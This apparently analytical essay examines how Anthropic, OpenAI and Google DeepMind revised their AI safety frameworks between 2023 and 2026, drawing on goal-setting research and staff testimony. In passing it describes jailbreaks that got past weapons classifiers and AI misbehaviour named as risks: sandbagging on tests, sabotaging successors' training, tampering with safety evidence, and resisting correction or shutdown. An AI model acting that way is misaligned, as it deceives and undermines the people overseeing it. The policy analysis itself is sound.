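Looking for dangers that nobody has listed is novel work with many possible approaches. A learning goal for a safety team might be to investigate, before each major release, a fixed number of ways the model could cause severe harm that the framework doesn't mention. That goal is still specific and checkable, but it directs attention to dangers outside the list. OpenAI's 2023 promise to search for "unknown unknowns" had the same aim. A number and a deadline would have made that promise easier to check and harder to put off.

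### Targets and old strengths in organizations

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), by Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, examines targets in English hospitals, where the groups of people were much larger. From 2001 the government rated each hospital trust from zero to three stars, based heavily on a few key targets, and managers of failing trusts risked losing their jobs. One target covered the share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department, which fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004.

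Bevan and Hood observe that managing by targets means treating the measured part of performance as if it could stand for the whole. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of entry. An eye hospital in Bristol met its waiting-time target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Bevan and Hood cite evidence that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and that the true number was probably higher.

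Unlike the radiologists, staff at the eye hospital noticed the problem. They knew that patients needed follow-up appointments, and they recorded the harm in incident forms. The hospital gave these patients lower priority because the penalties applied to something else. A safety framework could likewise lead a company to neglect a risk that everyone there can name, and telling staff to keep an open mind would then do nothing. The company would have to change what it rewards or reserve people and money for work the framework doesn't list.

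Still, there is good evidence that the English targets did not generally damage other care. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010), by Carol Propper and colleagues, compared England with another part of the United Kingdom that did not have the same regime, and also used data on individual English hospitals. It found that the targets reduced waiting times without an apparent decline in other aspects of care. An average can hide serious harm at one eye hospital, but the study is a reason not to assume that whatever a target omits will suffer. Professional standards and patients' complaints protected much of the hospital care that had no target, whereas an AI risk that has not yet harmed anyone has no victims to complain.

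Companies also neglect new problems for reasons other than set targets. For *Core Capabilities and Core Rigidities* (1992), Dorothy Leonard-Barton studied 20 development projects at five firms. She defines a core capability as the skills, technical systems, management systems and values that together give a firm its advantage. When a project needs something different, these can obstruct it, and she then calls them "core rigidities". For example, fields outside the firm's traditional strength have lower status, so projects that need them have more trouble attracting good people.

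At an AI company with an excellent biology testing team, tools, hiring and prestige could all favour more biology testing. Leonard-Barton's projects are illustrations and can't establish how often this kind of rigidity occurs. They also complicate the case against frameworks, since the firms became rigid through success, not because they had published a promise. A company that never wrote a framework but happened to hire biologists first might develop the same bias towards biology.

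### From one reader to a safety department

The laboratory studies tested individuals, usually for minutes, whereas an AI company may have hundreds of people working on safety. It can assign one group to the listed risks and another to everything else. Having more people also gives it more chances to notice something. If each radiologist with the narrow brief has a 66% chance of missing the breast mass, and their misses are independent, five of them will all miss it about 13% of the time. It would take nine of them to match one radiologist with the broad brief. Two would be enough for the lymph nodes, which fewer people missed.

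People in a company are likely to miss the same things, because they use the same threat models and tests and often have similar training. Giving one person a different assignment may therefore help more than adding a tenth person with the same assignment. But a separate group works only if it has access to the AI models and someone with authority listens to it. The Bristol staff who filled in incident forms had noticed the problem, but patients continued to lose their sight.

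Over months, testers talk to one another, read outside research and hear about incidents, so they have many more opportunities to correct an oversight than a radiologist has in three minutes. But over the same months, the company builds equipment, careers and reputations around its current tests, which makes those tests harder to change. Reporting schedules may also matter. Ordóñez and colleagues cite a comparison in which companies that issued frequent quarterly earnings reports met analysts' expectations more often but invested less in research and development. Other differences between the companies could explain this result, though it resembles Anthropic's complaint that testing every three months left too little time for better methods.

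These experiments compared specific goals with broad ones, not goals set years in advance with recent ones. The narrowing they found could also occur at a company without a precommitted framework, which still has to give its testers specific tasks. A precommitment may make the narrowing last longer if it keeps the same task in place after the reason for it has weakened. The experiments can't measure that, because the researchers never gave participants evidence that their goal was out of date to see whether they would drop it.

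There appears to be no published study that tests whether safety frameworks narrow the attention of AI safety teams. The closest evidence is testimony, including reports of distorted priorities at Anthropic, which may reflect budgets and management as much as attention. To test the effect directly, a researcher could train a model to have two dangers, one listed in a framework and one not, and randomly assign experienced testers to examine it with different briefs. Some would receive the framework's thresholds, and others would be asked to find any route to severe harm. The researcher would then count how many testers in each group found each danger. Halfway through, half of the testers in each group could receive a report suggesting that the unlisted danger had become the more serious one. If those with the thresholds were slower to switch, the experiment would have found lock-in in individuals,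 and repeating it with whole teams would show whether colleagues correct it.

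## What changed in the published frameworks

Anthropic keeps every old version of its safety framework online, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also published more than one version of theirs. Unlike the experiments on students and radiologists, these texts provide evidence about the AI companies themselves. A company may have changed a rule because it had learned something about the danger, because the old rule had become inconvenient, or for both reasons.

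Comparing versions shows what a company rewrote and when, but not what its staff paid attention to between versions. An outdated clause may have influenced nobody, and a new one may describe work that a team began a year earlier. Companies also choose how to describe their revisions. Anthropic's changelog lists eleven notable changes for October 2024, but gives the complete rewrite of February 2026 two sentences and a link to a separate post.

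Anthropic changed its definition of catastrophe without a changelog entry. In 2023, it defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation directly caused by a model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. By July 2026, it was using the term for "the most severe potential harms", such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. A higher threshold for catastrophe can put a danger outside the policy even if nobody removes that danger from a list.

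### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

| Version | Effective date | Days since previous version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | – | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 | AI research added as a risk; autonomous replication demoted; test methods freed; safeguards described by outcome |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 | Threshold added for help to state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two; promise to define the next safety level early dropped |
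| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | Security standard loosened to exclude more insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 | Pause commitment dropped; misaligned AI added as a risk; nuclear and radiological weapons dropped; Risk Reports and Roadmaps introduced |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 | AI research threshold clarified |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | Outside oversight tightened |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | Threshold for novel weapons redefined |
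| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 | AI research threshold redefined; reporting rules changed |

The first revision took almost 13 months, while the last four averaged 34 days each. The pace has since slowed. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current, nearly five months after it took effect.

Most of the quick revisions were small. Version 3.1 clarified two passages that readers had found unclear, and Anthropic said neither correction significantly changed the substance. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports (the company's recurring public assessments of its models) and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 added a requirement that Anthropic disclose when it redacts part of a public Risk Report, but loosened the rule on internal sharing. Anthropic must now share the fully unredacted text with at least 200 employees, rather than all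 staff with regular clearance.

A company can apparently correct a definition within weeks, but may take more than a year to reconsider its whole approach. Anthropic reorganized its policy in versions 2.0 and 3.0, which are 16 months apart, and OpenAI took 16 months to replace its December 2023 framework. Google DeepMind was faster, publishing versions in May 2024, February 2025 and September 2025.

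This fits Lohmann's argument that technical details are easier to change than promises the public understands. Anthropic's promise to pause lasted 29 months, longer than any other major element of its framework that it later dropped. But it may have lasted only because no model had yet forced the company to choose between pausing and breaking its promise.

### A placeholder that three companies gave up

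Anthropic's 2023 trigger for autonomous replication was a 50% success rate on a list of tasks related to gathering resources and surviving without human help. Anthropic later said that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threat was.

Anthropic didn't need much new evidence to turn the trigger into a checkpoint in 2024. It had already written in its 2023 policy that a model at this level probably couldn't persist in the real world or get past even simple measures to keep it from stealing its own weights. The main reason for strong security was that a person might steal the model and misuse it. The threshold was therefore stricter than it needed to be for the danger Anthropic had described.

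The change also helped Anthropic, which was still building its ASL-3 protections in October 2024, because removing a trigger reduced the chance that it would need those protections before they were ready. On balance this looks like an honest correction, since the company had described the weakness of the threat in advance and kept the checkpoint as a prompt for more testing.

The old threshold also seems to have constrained the staff very little. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that its testers had already replaced the placeholder tasks with better ones, although the policy could be read as requiring a formal revision first. A team that drops an outdated test before the board has approved the change has arguably broken a rule, but it isn't locked into using that test.

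Google DeepMind and OpenAI made similar changes. DeepMind's first framework had a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself, but the second version, in February 2025, dropped it. In April 2025, OpenAI moved autonomous replication from its main list of risks to a group for further research. All three companies had demoted the same danger within six months. They may all have been responding to the same evidence, but they also read one another's frameworks, so their agreement counts for less than three independent judgments would.

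### Freeing the test methods

Anthropic's first policy set unusually exact rules for testing. The company had to test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods. The tests also had to give a warning while the model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level.

Together, the two numbers meant that a model that barely avoided setting off the warning could grow fourfold before its next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below the danger level. Testers also had to try to draw out a model's hidden abilities with extra training and other techniques, using about 1% of the original training effort.

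In 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold interval but dropped the sixfold buffer and the 1% rule. Testers now had to match the effort they expected from real attackers and informally estimate how much later research would add to models' capabilities. The company said that specific methods could become outdated as research advanced, and that the science of testing was not mature enough to predict precisely how large a buffer should be.

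The company had some experience to support this. Besides the replaced tasks, Anthropic admitted to three lapses during the first year:

- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- Some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- Tests in one area of risk were not designed to provide the sixfold buffer.

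The company judged that each of these lapses posed minimal risk at most. It concluded from them that it needed a more flexible policy and better compliance tracking.

This was evidence about the rules and showed little about how dangerous the models were. Anthropic had found that it couldn't reliably measure a sixfold buffer. Keeping the number would have given outsiders false reassurance, though dropping it left them less to check the company against. Its decision to double the interval between tests in response to the late ones is less convincing. A three-day delay hardly shows that the interval needed to be doubled, and the complaint about rushed testing was a better reason.

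### Four attempts to define automated AI research

In 2023, Anthropic mentioned AI research only as an early guess about what a later safety level might cover. A year later, it added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. Anthropic said such models could make progress too fast for the company to assess new risks, and might be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields.

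Adding this risk created obligations around an ability that AI companies want their models to have, so it's good evidence that a framework can adopt a new threat model even against the company's commercial interest, though defining the threshold was much harder than adding the risk.

In March 2025, Anthropic split its AI research and development threshold in two. The lower threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher one was the ability to dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute. In February 2026, the company replaced both with a single threshold, which a model could meet by helping to compress two years of AI progress into one.

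Readers asked whether this meant twice as much progress or twice as much output per researcher. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that it meant progress. Its example is a year in which training compute triples and better methods triple what developers get from it, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that rate would fit two such years of progress into one, for 81-fold growth (9 × 9). Making each researcher twice as productive might speed up progress much less, because doubling research inputs doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

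In its July 2026 revision, Anthropic decided that AI could double the rate of progress without meeting the threshold if it only offset a slowdown elsewhere. Suppose effective compute would have grown threefold in a year without AI tools, but grew ninefold with them. AI would have doubled the rate of progress, since two years of threefold growth make ninefold growth. But if effective compute had also grown ninefold a year in earlier years, there would be no visible acceleration. Anthropic meant the threshold to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, and argued that in this case the existing trend may simply continue.

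This is a sensible reading of the threshold's purpose. The revision also made the threshold harder to cross at a time when Anthropic's models were close to it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the models Anthropic had on 15 July, a week after the revision took effect. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

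Under the July policy, some of the company's promises about competitors begin to apply once a model crosses the threshold. If a Risk Report covers such a model and has significant redactions, an outside reviewer must see a fuller version and publish an assessment.

Any relief the new wording gave Anthropic was brief. In an amended stock-market filing of 10 November 2026, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company said that it had met the threshold. The threshold covers progress that the company either observes or expects, so it could base this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. According to the technical report on its newest released model, dated a day earlier, that model probably fell short.

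The threshold for novel weapons also changed. In March 2025 it covered models that could help state weapons programmes with moderate resources. By July 2026 it covered models that could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to design and use a new weapon. The focus moved from the type of attacker to the scarce expertise an attacker needs. Anthropic said only that the May 2026 revision would better track the threat it was concerned about, so outsiders cannot tell what evidence prompted the change.

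### Safeguards loosened just before they were due

Two revisions in spring 2025 came shortly before Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 on 22 May.

On 31 March, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before training models that needed the level below. It explained that thresholds for different dangers don't fall neatly into levels, so the promise would add needless complexity. It promised to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In the same version, it added a higher threshold for weapons and another for AI research, which was part of the work the old promise had required. The reasoning is plausible, but Anthropic had made the promise in 2023 and withdrew it about seven weeks before announcing its first ASL-3 model.

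On 14 May, eight days before the ASL-3 announcement, Anthropic narrowed the security standard. The previous version had excluded from its scope only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, such as an employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

Anthropic justified this using its threat models. In the weapons scenario, many people use a model without its protections, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. Few employees could steal the model, so excluding them would make little difference to the risk. In the AI research scenario, AI systems sabotage the company from within, which usually requires no theft.

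The argument about weapons doesn't account for a single insider stealing the weights and posting them online, which would also give large numbers of people an unprotected model. Even if the company considers such a theft unlikely, it cited no new evidence that it had become less likely since October 2024. Given the timing, convenience probably played a large part in the change.

The 2026 rewrite brought back protection against insiders, though for more capable models. Anthropic now recommends that, once AI can automate AI research, developers protect against misuse by any employee, including the chief executive. Its own plans for that stage include logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed the protection against insiders and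 the recommendation that it cover the chief executive.

Anthropic also loosened its requirements for less capable models in 2024. It stopped promising to protect them against distillation (training a copy on a model's outputs) because they hadn't reached a dangerous threshold. The savings came from matching the safeguard to the danger.

### The end of the promise to pause

The most visible commitment in Anthropic's 2023 policy was to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever it could build them faster than it could make them safe. The company said it would manage its finances to be able to afford a pause. In May 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

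In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment with a list of measures it plans to take whatever other companies do and a list of more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

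The company therefore changed its policy because of a forecast about competitors, not because of evidence that AI had become less dangerous. The forecast may be right. But the problem was already familiar in 2023, when METR warned about careless developers racing ahead, and the company made a binding commitment anyway. By 2026, it had mainly changed how it weighed the disadvantages of pausing alone.

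This makes the dropped promise a poor example of lock-in. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, concludes that being honest about constraints is better on balance than keeping commitments a company won't follow. It adds that the overall effect depends on how Anthropic carries out the new policy and how other companies react. If the old promise was also distorting Anthropic's safety work, as some people at the company have said, there could have been some lock-in that the policy texts don't show.

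Anthropic did pause nine months later, though no rule clearly required it. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 the company stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argued for slowing down.

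The episode shows that a company can hold back through judgment alone, at least once. But this restraint applied only to release, whereas the 2023 promise had also covered training more capable models. A company that pauses voluntarily can also resume whenever it chooses, so rivals and staff have less reason to rely on the pause.

The same rewrite gave the danger from misaligned AI its own entry. The entry covers AI systems that an organization relies on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this danger to matter first inside AI companies, where a model might influence its successors' training or tamper with evidence about their safety.

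Anthropic had already described this danger in May 2025, when it cited the risk of internal sabotage to justify excluding human insiders. It gave the risk its own entry nine months later, but started working on it sooner. If a model had crossed the lower AI research threshold, Anthropic would have had to identify the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, it concluded that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross that threshold, but admitted that this was getting harder to establish and depended on more subjective judgment than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

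Two weeks later, the company had removed the lower threshold, and the new entry required a similar kind of report. The company had dropped a test it could barely apply but kept the work the test was meant to trigger. This is perhaps the best example among its policy changes of a framework adapting to new evidence.

The rewrite also narrowed the list of weapons to chemical and biological ones. Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against those, though the details can change as long as the measures stay at least as robust. This resembles the minimum that Amador and colleagues recommend for someone who expects temptation. As a result, protection against the first danger on Anthropic's list is now among the company's firmest promises, while the company offers no guarantees about the newer dangers.

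### Promises that depend on rivals

The part of Anthropic's policy that deals with competitors has changed the most. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous language models were no excuse for its own. It said it would substantially loosen its policy only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would consult governments and, as far as possible, make its case in public.

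The 2024 clause was broader, since it applied if any rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In 2026 the company replaced it with commitments for three situations:

- If Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research, or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
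- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and will delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

These commitments reverse the default when Anthropic is unsure about its rivals. The 2024 policy required it to keep its safeguards unless it had reason to think that a competitor was doing worse on safety. The 2026 policy requires it to delay only if it has good evidence that its competitors are far behind or doing well on safety. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies, and in those cases the new policy lets it carry on.

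Some checks remain. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by the risks that other companies create anyway, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. The company must also describe its competitors' abilities and safeguards and explain how the comparison affected its decision. Halac and Yared recommend this kind of burden of proof for exceptions, although claims about rivals remain hard to check.

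OpenAI added its own clause in April 2025, which lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind had added a looser condition in February 2025, writing that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other organizations adopt similar ones.

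All three companies therefore made their promises depend more on what competitors do between 2024 and 2026. This helps each company avoid being the only one to hold back, but it also gives the others a reason to hold back less. None of the three clauses is based on evidence about the dangers.

### Persuasion and the dangers nobody has listed

OpenAI's first revision changed its list of risks more than its procedures.

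| Category in December 2023 | What OpenAI did in April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Kept it on the main list |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Kept biological and chemical; moved nuclear and radiological to further research |
| Model autonomy | Kept AI self-improvement; moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to further research |
| Persuasion | Removed it |
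| Unknown unknowns | Removed it |

It also added two subjects for research: models that deliberately underperform on tests and models that undermine their safeguards. It replaced the old four-level scale, which ran from low to critical, with two levels. A model with "high" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "critical" capability also needs them during development.

To join the main list, a risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A net new risk is one that AI adds to existing dangers, and an instantaneous or irremediable one leaves no time to respond once it begins.

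OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through other measures, including its guidelines for model behavior, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations. Campaigns to change people's opinions usually work gradually, so the company can reasonably argue that persuasion doesn't fit criteria designed for sudden disasters. But OpenAI wrote those criteria in the same revision that removed the persuasion category, and it could have chosen different ones.

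When OpenAI assessed GPT-4o in August 2024, it rated persuasion borderline medium and the other three categories low. A medium rating didn't restrict release under the 2023 framework, but a high one would have. By moving persuasion out of the framework, OpenAI gave up a rule that could have stopped it from selling a very persuasive chatbot. The new criteria explain the removal, but they aren't evidence that the danger had shrunk.

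The removal of unknown unknowns bears more directly on lock-in. Mowshowitz objected that a framework needs a place for unknown risks before anyone has identified them. OpenAI's criteria exclude such risks because nobody can measure a danger that hasn't been described. OpenAI reasoned that the main list should contain risks it can prepare for. It said it would look for new risks through a broader assessment, drawing on its own research and outside experts, and add them to the main list or the research list when they seemed real enough.

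Mowshowitz's objection has force because requiring risks to be measurable favours dangers that people already study. A new threat has no tests at first, and a company may not pay for tests until the threat is on its list. OpenAI's research categories reduce this problem because they can include a risk before it has a threshold, but someone still has to identify the risk first.

It's less clear how much OpenAI lost in practice. The 2023 promise had no number or deadline, so readers can't tell from the two versions of the text whether deleting it ended a serious programme or just removed a heading with no work behind it.

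The revision also left much of the original framework in place. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI decided in August 2026 to rewrite the document, which still mostly dated from December 2023. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) shows that the company was still using the existing thresholds two weeks later.

Google DeepMind made the opposite change on persuasion. Its first framework, in May 2024, set "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The second version expanded the biosecurity category to include chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, recommended a level of security for each threshold, and added an approach to deceptive alignment, in which an AI system deliberately undermines human control.

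In September 2025, the third version of Google DeepMind's framework added a threshold for harmful manipulation. It covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, leading to harm on a severe scale. The company said the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people. The same version extended the company's safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research, and addressed models that might resist being corrected or shut down.

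OpenAI had removed persuasion only five months earlier. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar products and access to much the same public research, so the evidence alone can't explain their opposite decisions. They were partly applying different criteria. OpenAI considered whether the harm would be sudden or irreversible, while Google DeepMind considered whether it could be severe in particular high-stakes settings. A company checking whether its list of dangers is out of date therefore has to re-examine its criteria for listing them as well as the evidence on each danger.

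## What Anthropic's staff and outside critics say the commitments did

Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) is the fullest insider account of how a safety framework affected a company's work. He posted it the day Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea behind the policy, began advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted the policy, joined full-time in January 2025 and led the 2026 rewrite. He argues that the old policy led to valuable safety work, but that by the end it was distorting the company's priorities and its judgment of risk.

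### What the policy got done

Karnofsky's main success story is resistance to jailbreaks. He believes that without something like the policy, Anthropic's models would be less resistant to attempts to get help with chemical and biological weapons. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy put pressure on them.

Much of the work was coordination. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep them cheap to run. Other staff handled complaints about harmless requests the classifiers blocked, decided which customers could have exemptions, and made sure partners selling access to the models applied the same rules. These people had different managers, other urgent work and their own opinions about what was dangerous. The leadership had publicly backed the goal, so anyone who endangered it could expect objections.

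Anthropic also counts the classifiers as a success in its assessment of the policy. It says it was able to introduce the ASL-3 safeguards at a reasonable cost, and that some other companies have since built similar classifiers for biological weapons. The claim that the policy made the difference is plausible because blocking requests annoys paying customers and brings in no revenue.

How well the protections work is less certain. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied to Karnofsky with an estimate that anyone could jailbreak any model for a particular question in about ten hours, which would hardly delay a serious attacker. Other commenters noted that his example involved a chemical weapon, which the safeguards didn't cover at the time. A member of the team behind that example agreed, but said the team later got past the biological filters too, after about 40 hours of work,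 and reported the weakness so it could be fixed. This suggests that the protections are a real obstacle for amateurs, the people in Anthropic's threat model, and a modest one for experts.

Karnofsky himself is unsure whether this resistance was worth the effort. He asks whether moderate protection on many topics might have been better than strong protection on a few. A forcing function can make a company reach a goal that isn't the best use of its staff.

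He also credits the report that Anthropic wrote in May 2025 to justify its ASL-3 safeguards. When staff later considered weakening a safeguard, they often remarked that they would have to explain the change in the next update. This discouraged them from taking more risk but left them free to change a measure that no longer made sense.

### Where the effort went wrong

The policy also started a company-wide push on security. Much of that effort went into a few measures to stop people stealing model weights, especially limits on how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems. Karnofsky thinks the company was right to expand its security work and that the limits were a reasonable bet. But he worries that the company underinvested in many small, unglamorous improvements that would have helped against a wide range of attacks.

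This is the closest his account comes to describing lock-in, with some caveats. He compares Anthropic's security work with a better plan, not with what the company would have done without a policy. Without one, it might have hired fewer security staff and neglected both kinds of work. He still considers weight theft extremely important. He changed his mind about priorities after learning how hard it is to stop the strongest attackers, so the outdated part was his estimate of what a defence could achieve.

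Staff also disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard required. Some thought it required protecting the weights from technically skilled employees who were authorized to use them, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it did not cover such employees, and he believes the company would probably have met that lower standard even without the limits on data transfer. Anthropic cited its threat models when it formally excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard in May 2025, but Karnofsky's account suggests that lack of time was also a factor.

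The next level, ASL-4, caused more trouble. Anthropic had never defined it in detail, but according to Karnofsky, people generally understood it to mean protecting model weights from state-backed attackers. The company's leaders thought models had a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

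The goal was so remote that the staff had no usable plan. They could try approaches that were unlikely to work and would probably waste resources, or improve security step by step and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon. Karnofsky says the urgency of the ASL-3 work was gone.

The same requirement meant that if Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to pause or slow down, which could do the company extreme damage. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He later explained that he meant psychological pressure, not orders from executives, and he doesn't think it led the company to make any unreasonable decisions.

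Outside evidence on this point is limited. One commenter noted that Noam Brown of OpenAI had called Anthropic's tests for ruling out automated AI research inadequate. Brown works for a competitor, and a weak test doesn't prove that anyone wanted a particular answer. But Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that its finding about Claude Opus 4.6 rested partly on subjective judgment, so pressure to reach a particular answer could have affected it.

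The policy rewrite took effect in February 2026, a year after Karnofsky began pushing for it. Anthropic published two smaller revisions during that time, so its formal procedure for revisions can't have been the main obstacle. Karnofsky says the old requirements distorted safety work daily during that year. He would still like revisions to involve some friction, but less than this one did.

### The argument against fixed promises

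Karnofsky draws a general lesson from this experience, which has three steps:

1. A fixed promise helps only if its authors foresee the future well enough to choose the right one.
2. The authors of the 2023 policy did not foresee it well enough.
3. A company should therefore set public goals that are ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial, and should remain able to change them.

The first step overstates how much foresight a commitment needs. As in the economic models, a rule only has to do better than the judgment of people under pressure. A promise can also change the future it applies to. One commenter compared the pause commitment to nuclear deterrence, in which retaliating after an attack may be pointless, but the threat to retaliate is meant to prevent one. A credible promise to pause might similarly have discouraged a race. Karnofsky doubts this because he thinks some competitors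 would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. If he is right, the comparison fails, since deterrence works only on rivals who would be hurt if the threat were carried out.

The evidence for the second step is mixed. Anthropic found capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Several times its models came close to a threshold without clearly crossing it. In biology, the models passed most of the quick tests, while slower studies gave ambiguous results and finished after more powerful models had appeared. Anthropic added safeguards when in doubt, but because it was uncertain, it had a weak case for asking governments and other companies to act. In its 2023 advice, METR assumed that a company invoking its escape clause could warn of immediate catastrophic danger. Karnofsky now thinks there is a long grey zone between the point where a company can no longer show its models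 are safe and the point where it can convince others they are dangerous.

But people did foresee some of the problems. On security, the main mistake was making a promise despite known doubts. Karnofsky writes that he already thought security against state attackers was unachievable if very powerful AI arrived soon. He supported the goal anyway because he thought it useful to agree on what was desirable, and he expected companies to object to anything impossible. Habryka says he repeatedly told Anthropic employees that the company couldn't meet the standard, and that nearly all of them dismissed the warning.

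The third step still requires foresight, because Anthropic has to predict which goals will be robustly beneficial. Jailbreak resistance looked beneficial and proved achievable, but Karnofsky still can't say whether it was worth the effort. Requiring goals to be achievable can also exclude dangers that nobody knows how to reduce. Anthropic leaves those dangers to its recommendations for the whole industry.

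When Karnofsky and his colleagues wrote the new Roadmap, a public list of non-binding safety goals, they asked the people who would do the work whether each goal was feasible and in what circumstances they would regret having set it. The second question is a good safeguard against lock-in, because answering it requires describing in advance how a goal could become outdated.

One of the new goals, set in February 2026, was to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as effective as all the participants in Anthropic's public reward scheme combined. Anthropic was only moderately confident of meeting it by the target date of 1 January 2027. According to the company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with reward schemes it had run between April and September. This suggests that a goal can motivate work without the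 threat of a pause, although Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself. The goal covered only the classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, so a non-binding target can also keep effort on the oldest danger on the list.

### Broken promises

Most of the critics don't argue that Anthropic should have kept its pause commitment whatever the consequences. Mowshowitz approves of the company admitting the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. But he objects that people had relied on the promise, and that breaking it makes later cooperation harder, both with Anthropic and between AI companies and governments.

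There is good evidence that Anthropic's promise sounded firm. When the company made other rules in its policy more flexible in October 2024, it said in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus passing the Sirens.

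He also quotes an exchange in which a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic couldn't have read the policy. After the 2026 rewrite, Hubinger said that he had been describing what the policy required, not predicting that it would never change. Habryka answered that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time.

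Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, considers that exchange a poor example but accepts much of the criticism. He says the first policy and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments seem much more ironclad than they turned out to be, which he calls poor judgment, including on his own part. He also agrees that the policy played some part in recruiting people who cared about safety. His account deserves considerable weight because he was conceding a point against his own employer. Karnofsky is less convinced. He had always expected major changes, and says he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what and who relied on it.

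The written policy allowed revisions and contained an escape clause, so Anthropic didn't violate its terms. But a company that benefits when recruits and critics treat its policy as a firm promise will lose trust if it later relies on those provisions.

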